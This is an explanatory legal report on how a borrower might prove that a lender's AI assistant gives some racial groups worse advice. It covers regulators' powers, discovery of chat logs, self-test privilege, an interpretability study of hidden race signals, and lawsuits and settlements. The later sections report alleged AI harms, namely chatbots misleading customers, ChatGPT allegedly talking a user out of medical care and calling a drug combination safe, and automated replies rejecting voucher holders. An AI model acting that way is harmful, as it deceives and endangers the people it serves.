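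The agencies still have these powers but use them less. The CFPB said in a memo that it would not assess bias "based solely on statistical evidence", which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its examinations in July 2025. Examiners can still look for disparate treatment, and a replay that changes only a name is evidence of it. Examination findings are normally confidential, so Rosa would probably never learn them.

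State insurance commissioners have similar powers. In a *market conduct examination*, they review how an insurer sells policies, handles claims and responds to complaints. Under a 2023 model bulletin that roughly half the states have adopted, insurers should expect questions about how they govern and test AI, including outside suppliers' systems. How far an examination goes depends on the state and on whether its staff can evaluate a language model.

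The EU's AI Act lets national authorities demand the technical documentation for a high-risk system and the data used to train and test it. If those are not enough, they can obtain the source code. For banks and insurers, the authority will usually be the existing financial supervisor. Bodies that enforce equality law can also request the documentation and ask for a technical test. But the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, so the documentation may not exist yet. Data protection authorities already have broad powers to obtain personal data and inspect equipment. These powers can cover chat logs, whether or not the assistant is high-risk.

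### What a plaintiff can obtain in court

A plaintiff in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other side through *discovery*. She first has to file a complaint with enough facts to make her claim plausible. Paired tests run from outside the company help most at this stage.

In the leading dispute over chatbot logs, The New York Times and other plaintiffs sued OpenAI over copyright and asked for a sample of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). A magistrate judge ordered it to produce 20 million with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026. The court found the logs relevant and the burden of producing them proportionate, and concluded that removing identities and restricting who could see the logs adequately protected users'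 privacy (Susskind, *Discoverability of AI Data*, 2026).

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and hand over only those. A similar ruling would matter a great deal to Rosa, because if the lender could choose which conversations to produce, she could count the bad answers but not work out how common they were.

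The same magistrate judge had earlier refused to make The New York Times produce records of its own use of AI. The court did not consider the records relevant to the central issue, and it estimated that reviewing the more than 80,000 entries would cost the newspaper over $1 million. Rosa's lawyers should therefore ask for a random sample of refinancing conversations from a fixed period, rather than every chat the lender has.

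Without names and addresses, Rosa's experts cannot estimate anyone's ethnicity or see the cue that may have changed the advice, a problem the copyright plaintiffs did not have. The court could order the lender to attach a group label to each conversation before deleting the name. It could also appoint a neutral expert to replay the conversations inside the lender's system and give both sides only the scores.

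Plaintiffs can obtain design records too. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), patients' families accuse an insurer of using an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that their policies covered. On March 9, 2026, the federal court in Minnesota granted all or part of their requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. According to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026), the order covers how the algorithm works, what the company wanted it to achieve and who helped design it. The families sued in 2023 and waited more than two years for this order, which does not decide whether the insurer did anything wrong.

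Discovery also lets a company demand evidence from the people suing it. Music publishers who sued Anthropic over copyright had to argue three times about whether the company could see the prompts they had used to investigate its model, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026). An investigator who plans to use test results in court should assume that the company may ask for the rest of the results, including those from tests that found no gap.

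### Self-tests that can stay private

A lender may have tested its assistant and found that it gives customers like Rosa worse advice. Under ECOA and Regulation B, the lender can sometimes keep that result from Rosa and the government. Congress created this privilege in 1996 because lenders might not look for discrimination if the results could be used against them.

The privilege covers the results of a *self-test*, which a lender designs specifically to check whether it complies with ECOA. The test must also produce information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files and credit records. Sending testers into a branch qualifies, but an audit like that of Coots and colleagues would not be privileged if a lender did it internally, because it is a statistical analysis of past loans.

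A scripted audit of an assistant probably qualifies for privilege because it generates new answers, while a comparison of logged conversations probably does not. Replaying old messages to produce new answers falls in between. A lender could reasonably argue that the new answers are privileged, but the original logs would remain open to discovery.

If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the privilege applies only if the lender takes corrective action that is likely to fix both the cause and the effects. The lender loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them in its own defense. Even if the privilege applies, Rosa can find out that a test took place, what method the lender used and what period it covered, which may be enough for her experts to repeat it.

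The Fair Housing Act has a similar privilege for mortgage lenders. Neither privilege was written for claims under state consumer protection law, so a plaintiff who sues under such a law may have a better chance of seeing the test results, unless the lender's lawyers ran the test and can claim attorney-client privilege.

### Race signals inside a model that looks fair

A developer can also examine the model itself. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Anyone with access to these can check whether the model still distinguishes between groups when its answers show no difference between them.

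*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. The decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 of which favored the white name. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for the gap, so any gap in approvals on these applications was very small.

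The average difference between the model's activations for the two sets of names grew through the layers, from near 0 to about 1,200 on the researchers' scale, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. Even at its peak, the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations.

To test whether this difference could affect a decision, the researchers multiplied it and added it back while the model was running. Pushing approved white applicants toward the Black names in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials, but pushing denied Black applicants toward the white names rarely produced an approval. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so changing the name alone doesn't explain the result. In another model, Qwen2.5, the push worked mainly on Black applicants, so it is hard to generalize about which group is at risk.

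On one reading, this is a hidden danger because the model has learned an association between race and creditworthiness, and its training has only stopped that association from affecting the answer. A new system prompt or a model update might allow it to affect answers again, and an audit of the old version would not reveal that risk. The researchers favor this view and want regulators to require tests of a model's internals as well as its outputs.

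The other reading is that the information is present but unused. A model that can write "Dear Rosa" has to represent the name somehow, and names are associated with ethnicity. The researchers multiplied the difference by up to 40, a far larger change than a name makes by itself. They acknowledge that the information may have legitimate uses, such as personalization, and that removing it could make the model less capable. They also found no specific feature inside the model that represented race.

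In an older study, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) examined models from mid-2024 that did use the signal and gave Black and white applicants different loan terms. When they adjusted the activations to counteract race, the gap shrank by a third on average and by up to 70%. In these models, the internal signal helped explain a gap already visible in the answers and gave the developer a way to reduce it.

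For Gemma 3, the evidence better supports the second reading as a description of how the model treated these applicants, and the first is a good reason to retest whenever something changes. A signal that changes no answers has not harmed Rosa and would not prove disparate treatment. Her lender may be unable to look for such a signal anyway, because companies that use a closed model through an API usually cannot see its activations. The lender can still replay the same conversations after every change to the model or its instructions and compare the answers that customers would read.

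## Enforcement actions and lawsuits so far

As of December 6, 2026, no public lawsuit or enforcement action appears to have alleged that an assistant built on a language model gave one group of customers worse advice than another. Bank examiners may have handled such a case confidentially, or the parties may have settled one privately, but a plaintiff could not cite it.

If Rosa sued her lender, her lawyers would have to argue from cases about loan officers, scoring models and chatbots that misled customers regardless of who they were. Most defendants in those cases settled without admitting wrongdoing or are still contesting the claims, so much of what was alleged remains unproven. Only Air Canada was found liable, in a dispute over a few hundred dollars.

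A suit about college advertising resembles a case about an AI assistant giving some customers worse advice. Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) accuses Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of denying Black users information about public colleges and giving them information about for-profit colleges instead. According to the complaint, students at for-profit colleges end up with the most debt and are less likely to graduate. The plaintiff, a civil rights group called the Equal Rights Center, is therefore objecting that the quality of the information people get depends on their race. However, Meta's software was choosing what to display, not responding to requests for advice.

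A Chicago borrower's complaint was closer to Rosa's. The borrower, an African American woman buying a home in a majority-Black neighborhood, alleged that the defendants gave her worse loan terms and denied her a "float down" option, which would have cut her interest rate if market rates fell. According to Orrick's *District court dismisses proposed mortgage discrimination class action with prejudice* (2026), a federal court dismissed the case on February 5, 2026. Because the dismissal was with prejudice, she cannot file the same claims again. Borrowers in her position usually know only what their own lender offered them. Paired tests could give a court other offers to compare with theirs.

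### Automated replies to renters with vouchers

The case most like Rosa's in form involves an automated leasing assistant. The landlord Harbor Group used software from PERQ to answer messages from people looking for apartments. Elizabeth Richardson, who had a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent, complained about how Harbor's properties treated voucher holders. The fair housing group Open Communities then investigated in several states. Richardson and the group sued Harbor, PERQ and others in federal court in Illinois in September 2023. Open Communities alleged that the defendants used artificial intelligence to impose a blanket ban on vouchers.

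The Fair Housing Act does not specifically protect voucher holders, so the plaintiffs argued that the ban had a disparate impact because it fell most heavily on Black renters. They also relied on an Illinois law that forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income.

The defendants settled and agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income. Open Communities got the right to monitor them for two years. PERQ also promised not to supply automated replies that break the Act by "automatically denying housing" to voucher applicants, according to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the parties kept any payment secret.

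PERQ only supplied the software, yet it was a defendant and accepted obligations of its own in the settlement. A plaintiff with a mortgage claim might likewise sue the company that built the lender's AI assistant. The settlement does not establish that such a suit would succeed, because no court decided whether PERQ was liable.

The Harbor case was also much simpler to prove than Rosa's would be. A renter who mentions a voucher and reads that the building does not accept them knows at once that she has been turned away, and a few screenshots from different buildings can show that the refusal is a policy. Nobody refused Rosa anything, so she would need hundreds of answers to show a pattern.

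In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, filed in Massachusetts in 2022, two Black renters with housing vouchers and a community group challenged a score that SafeRent sold to landlords to predict how reliable a tenant would be. They alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored that a voucher guarantees much of the rent. In 2023 the court refused to dismiss their Fair Housing Act claim against the company. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting liability, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score.

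The SafeRent plaintiffs objected to what the score left out. A customer on disability benefits could make a similar argument if an assistant told her she could not afford a loan because it counted only wages as income. Unlike a SafeRent score, though, a conversation is not a single number that comes with a rejection, so the customer may not know when to object, and statisticians can't easily compare the advice across thousands of people.

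Plaintiffs who allege disparate impact may also have to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho points out in Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* that modeling choices can increase or reduce disparities even when the training data stay the same. For an assistant, the alternative might be a different model or a rewritten system prompt, and an expert could test either one on the same questions.

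### Mystery shoppers and a recording

The best evidence about unequal advice comes from the 2016 case against BancorpSouth, a regional bank based in Mississippi. According to Makar's *CFPB Relies on Mystery Shoppers*, the CFPB opened its investigation in 2013 after complaints about the bank. It then sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to six branches in Mississippi, Tennessee and Alabama. This was the first time the bureau had used testers to support a discrimination claim.

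The testers posed as first-time home buyers and visited the same branch within ten days of each other. The Black tester had slightly better finances, including a higher credit score and less debt, as in the bureau's later tests of small business lending. Subject to Inquiry's *BancorpSouth Bank Agrees to Pay More Than $10 Million* (2016) summarizes the allegation that loan officers on average treated the Black testers worse in the products they offered, the costs they estimated, the real estate agents they recommended and their overall helpfulness. Some gave Black testers information that would have restricted them to smaller loans, according to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau And Department Of Justice Action*.

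This is the kind of quality gap that matters to Rosa. The loan officers didn't refuse anyone, and a tester who saw only her own estimate would have had little reason to complain.

The government also had a recording of a 2012 meeting in which a manager told staff to turn down applications from minorities within 21 days, a deadline that did not apply to white applicants. The complaint alleged that the bank withheld help from "borderline" minority applicants, although its loan officers could generally help marginal applicants improve their credit. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Reach Settlement with BancorpSouth Bank*, employees made several racially insensitive comments during the meeting, followed by laughter.

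In one part of BancorpSouth, loan officers had wide discretion over approvals and prices. Drawing on loan records, the agencies alleged that the bank denied Black applicants first mortgages at 2.2 times the rate expected if they had been white, and second mortgages at 2.9 times that rate. They also accused the bank of *redlining*, or avoiding lending in neighborhoods because of their residents' race. Around Memphis, 9% of its applications came from neighborhoods where most residents belonged to minorities, compared with 27.6% for similar lenders.

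BancorpSouth agreed to a $10.6 million settlement, including a $3 million penalty and $2.78 million for Black customers whom it had allegedly overcharged or wrongly denied. The court approved the settlement on July 25, 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *United States and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. BancorpSouth Bank*. The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the court made no findings about them.

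Since the parties settled, nobody knows whether the tests would have been enough without the recording and the loan data. An investigator of an AI assistant may find no equivalent of the recording. The system prompt comes closest, but a model can treat customers differently without being instructed to. The allegation about discretion applies better to an assistant, because a model with a vague system prompt, like a loan officer with few rules, makes many small choices that nobody reviews.

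### Complaints that the data did not support

In November 2019, customers complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card (Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021)).

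The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analyzed data on about 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied for the card. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, according to Crowdfund Insider (2021). The complaints could still have been accurate. As with Claire and Rosa, the people being compared may have differed in other ways. Spouses who share a house and a bank account may have different debts and credit histories, so comparing their limits does not isolate the effect of sex.

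The department did find that weak customer service and a lack of transparency had damaged customers' trust. Banking Dive reported that, during the inquiry, the companies changed a rule that made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. An assistant would now handle those problems. An analysis of underwriting data can show whether women received lower limits than similar men, but not whether they received worse explanations of how to raise their limits.

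Massachusetts's investigation of Earnest, a student loan company, ended differently, with a settlement. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state's Attorney General alleged that the company failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm applicants who were not white or not citizens. The state alleged that one model considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that until 2023 Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

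The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement was an *assurance of discontinuance*, a promise to the state that ends an investigation without a trial. It rests on the state's general consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) reports that the state also alleged violations of federal fair lending law, and describes the settlement as a guide to what regulators expect of lenders that use automated systems.

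If other states adopt the idea that failing to control a known risk is itself unfair, they could act against a bank that launched an assistant without testing whether it gave some customers worse advice. They would still need evidence that the risk was real, which a scripted audit could provide. But Earnest's models decided who got loans rather than advising customers, and because the case settled, the state did not have to defend its theory in court.

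### Slower insurance claims

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in December 2022, two Black homeowners in Illinois alleged that State Farm's automated fraud screening subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny and delay. They relied on a survey of about 800 of the insurer's customers in the Midwest, in which 39% of white customers and 30% of Black customers said they had received payment within a month of submitting a claim, according to Courthouse News. State Farm responded that it took the filing seriously, that the suit did not reflect its values, and that it pays what it owes promptly.

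The survey is useful because the plaintiffs had no access to State Farm's records, but it has limits. If about 150 of the respondents were Black, the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap would run from about 1 to 17 points. Black and white customers may also have had different kinds of damage, such as burst pipes or kitchen fires, which take different amounts of time to process. Most importantly, the survey cannot show that software caused the delays.

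The plaintiffs did not need to prove that to start their case. In September 2023 the court let a disparate-impact claim against State Farm under the Fair Housing Act continue. Given the plaintiffs' account of how such tools can become biased, the court found it plausible that the algorithms had led to longer waits and more scrutiny for Black customers. It dismissed their claims under other parts of the Act. Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that in March, apparently of 2026, a federal judge again declined to dismiss the suit. No ruling appears to have decided whether State Farm discriminated.

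State Farm's customers could notice a slow payment and report it in a survey. Someone who gets a vague answer from an assistant about her deductible may remember it as a good one, so a survey of the assistant's customers would probably miss much of a quality gap. The early ruling may still help Rosa, because it suggests that a plaintiff can get past the first stage with a modest measured gap and a plausible account of how software produced it. A paired test of the assistant would be stronger evidence than the State Farm survey because it can rule out differences between the customers.

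### Bad advice without a comparison

Other plaintiffs argue that a chatbot's advice was bad, without comparing how it treated different groups. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight after his grandmother died (American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks*). The site's chatbot told him that he could claim the airline's bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation.

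Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada had negligently misled a customer, Jake Moffatt, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

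A bank can use a generative chatbot and pay for its errors, as it does for its employees' errors, so American Banker goes too far in saying that the case calls into question any use of one by a company that serves the public. The decision does not bind US courts, and the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, because the conversation took place in 2022. But the principle has spread. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

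Rosa's lender would therefore struggle to blame the assistant. But Moffatt won because the chatbot had misled him about a rule. Everything the assistant told Rosa is true, and a court may well decide that a bank does not owe every customer its best advice. She needs the answer Claire received to show what was wrong with her own.

Several plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice. A July 2026 complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT-4o repeatedly misdiagnosed a user named Scott and convinced him that medical help was unnecessary and might even kill him. If this is true, it is an extreme case of under-triage. That month, a California business owner also sued over legal advice, including allegedly defective confidentiality agreements (Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026)). Neither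 of these plaintiffs has to show that ChatGPT gave other users better advice.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia took action against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa's allegations include that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. The company also called for policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company.

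*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition relies partly on allegations from other people's lawsuits. In one of these lawsuits, parents allege that ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. The courts in those cases have not yet tested the allegations. Accounts like these may persuade a jury that ChatGPT is dangerous, but they cannot show how often it gives bad medical advice, or whether some patients get more of it than others.

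Arizona's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about safety, as announced in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. A state could make a similar claim about unequal advice if a lender had promised every customer impartial advice and its own tests showed otherwise. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, says state law lets her sue on behalf of all Iowans who have been hurt, so Bird would not need to find Rosa and prove Rosa's loss first.

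In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each misleading conversation as a violation, the penalty for 1,000 conversations would be $10 million. A court might instead count each advertisement, and then the number of affected customers would matter much less.

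Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, also alleging dangerous medical advice (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California sued in November, calling the company a "public nuisance" and accusing it of deceptive safety claims (KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). All of these government suits were filed within six months, so no court has had time to rule on whether the advice was unlawful.

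### How the cases began

| Case | What started it | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BancorpSouth | Complaints, then testers | Paired tests, a recording, loan data | Settled for $10.6 million; no admission |
| Apple Card | Complaints on Twitter | Data on about 400,000 applicants | No violation found |
| Earnest | A state investigation | The company's models and lending rules | Settled for $2.5 million |
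| State Farm | Homeowners' claims and a survey | The survey | Pending |
| SafeRent | Rejected applicants | How the score worked | Settled for about $2.3 million; no admission |
| Harbor Group | A renter's complaint, then an investigation in several states | Automated replies | Settled; no admission |
| Air Canada | One customer's loss | A screenshot | Customer won |
| Eight states and OpenAI | Reports of harm and earlier lawsuits | Individual conversations and safety claims | Pending |

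Most of these cases began with someone who could see that something had gone wrong, because a landlord had turned them away, an airline had refused them a refund, or their spouse had received a higher credit limit. Rosa has seen no such sign. A regulator who waits for complaints will probably never hear from the customers whom a quality gap affects most.

Complaints can start an investigation even when they do not describe the whole problem. Complaints about BancorpSouth led the CFPB to send testers, who found differences in treatment that no single customer could have seen. A complaint that a lender's AI assistant was rude or unhelpful could lead to a similar finding if the regulator ran a paired test instead of checking only that conversation.

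None of these cases is known to have begun with a bank examination or a scripted audit. Some could have begun with an examination, because examinations are confidential and a public case may not reveal that one prompted it. Published audits of AI models are recent, and nearly all tested a model rather than a particular bank's product. An audit of a named lender's live assistant would give a regulator a much better reason to open an investigation.

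Only the BancorpSouth case combined paired tests with the company's own data. This helps because each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Paired tests can show that staff treated matched customers differently, but the bureau tested only six branches. Loan records cover many more customers, who may differ in ways the records do not show. An investigator could combine both kinds of evidence for an AI assistant by testing it from outside and then demanding a sample of its conversations.

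### Orders that require testing

The Department of Justice's *Consent Order* with BancorpSouth contains terms that a court could adapt for an AI assistant. It required the bank to adopt policies that ensure "equal information and assistance" regardless of race, both for people who inquire about a mortgage and for those who apply. It also required the bank to undergo yearly audits and hire an outside consultant, whom the agencies had to approve.

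The bank had to test its loan prices and underwriting for racial disparities twice a year. The price analysis could normally control only for factors on the bank's rate sheets, so the bank could not explain away a gap with a reason it found afterwards. If the analysis showed a statistically significant racial gap in prices, the bank had 45 days to compensate the affected customers and take corrective action. It also had to send the agencies its results and the underlying data.

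In a case about an AI assistant, the court could order a replay of logged refinancing questions every six months instead of the price analysis. The lender would list in advance the facts that may justify different advice, such as a plan to sell the house soon. Any consistent difference in advice that those facts don't explain would count as a gap.

The trigger would need to change, because whether a gap is statistically significant depends on how many conversations the lender tests. With the 18% rate of disagreement from the earlier worked example, a replay of 50 questions would miss a gap of 10 points more often than not, while a replay of 100,000 would probably detect one of 0.4 points. A lender that wanted to avoid paying compensation would choose the smaller sample. The order should therefore set the sample size and the smallest gap that requires action.

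Other settlements gave outside groups a role. Open Communities monitors Harbor's treatment of voucher holders and helps write automated replies. In a Washington, D.C. case about apartments and vouchers, the defendants did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to compliance tests by the Equal Rights Center, which had sued them (Law360's *DC AG, Civil Rights Group Settle Voucher Bias Claims*). A similar order against a bank could require it to give a consumer group test accounts, which would solve the problems with identity checks and terms of service that block most outside audits.

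The Earnest settlement requires the company to test its models, keep written controls on how it uses them and report to the state. The SafeRent agreement goes further in one respect by barring the company from scoring voucher holders until outside experts have validated a score. A court could likewise forbid a lender's assistant from discussing refinancing until it passed a test. That would protect customers from bad advice but also deprive them of good advice, so it makes sense only if they can easily reach a human who gives better answers.

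### Which theories survive the 2026 changes

The federal changes would weaken a case like BancorpSouth but would not end it. The recording is evidence of intentional discrimination, which ECOA still forbids. JD Supra's *CFPB and DOJ Settle Fair Lending Claims* reports that the agencies also described the discrimination as "intentional and willful". But if loan officers' discretion produced unintended racial gaps, a disparate-impact claim under ECOA would no longer be available for new conduct unless a court rejects the 2026 rule. The claim about where the bank placed branches and sent advertisements would also be harder to bring under the ban on discouraging applicants, because that ban now covers only words and images.

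The paired tests are now weaker evidence under ECOA too. The testers only asked about mortgages, so they were prospective applicants, and the new discouragement standard does not involve comparing how a lender speaks to different people before they apply. The tests could still help prove that the bank intended to treat actual applicants differently. Because the tests concerned home loans, the agencies could also use them under the Fair Housing Act, where HUD's rule against giving borrowers different information closely matches what they tested.

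State Farm, SafeRent and Harbor faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Plaintiffs can still bring such claims, but they may get less help from the federal government. In the SafeRent case, the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement in 2023 supporting a broad reading of the Act. The current administration is unlikely to file a similar statement, given its order against disparate-impact liability.

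Earnest made student loans, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover. If Massachusetts brought the same case over new conduct, it could no longer count on ECOA for its disparate impact claim and would have to rely more on state law. The states suing OpenAI already rely on state consumer protection laws, so the changes to ECOA do not affect their claims.
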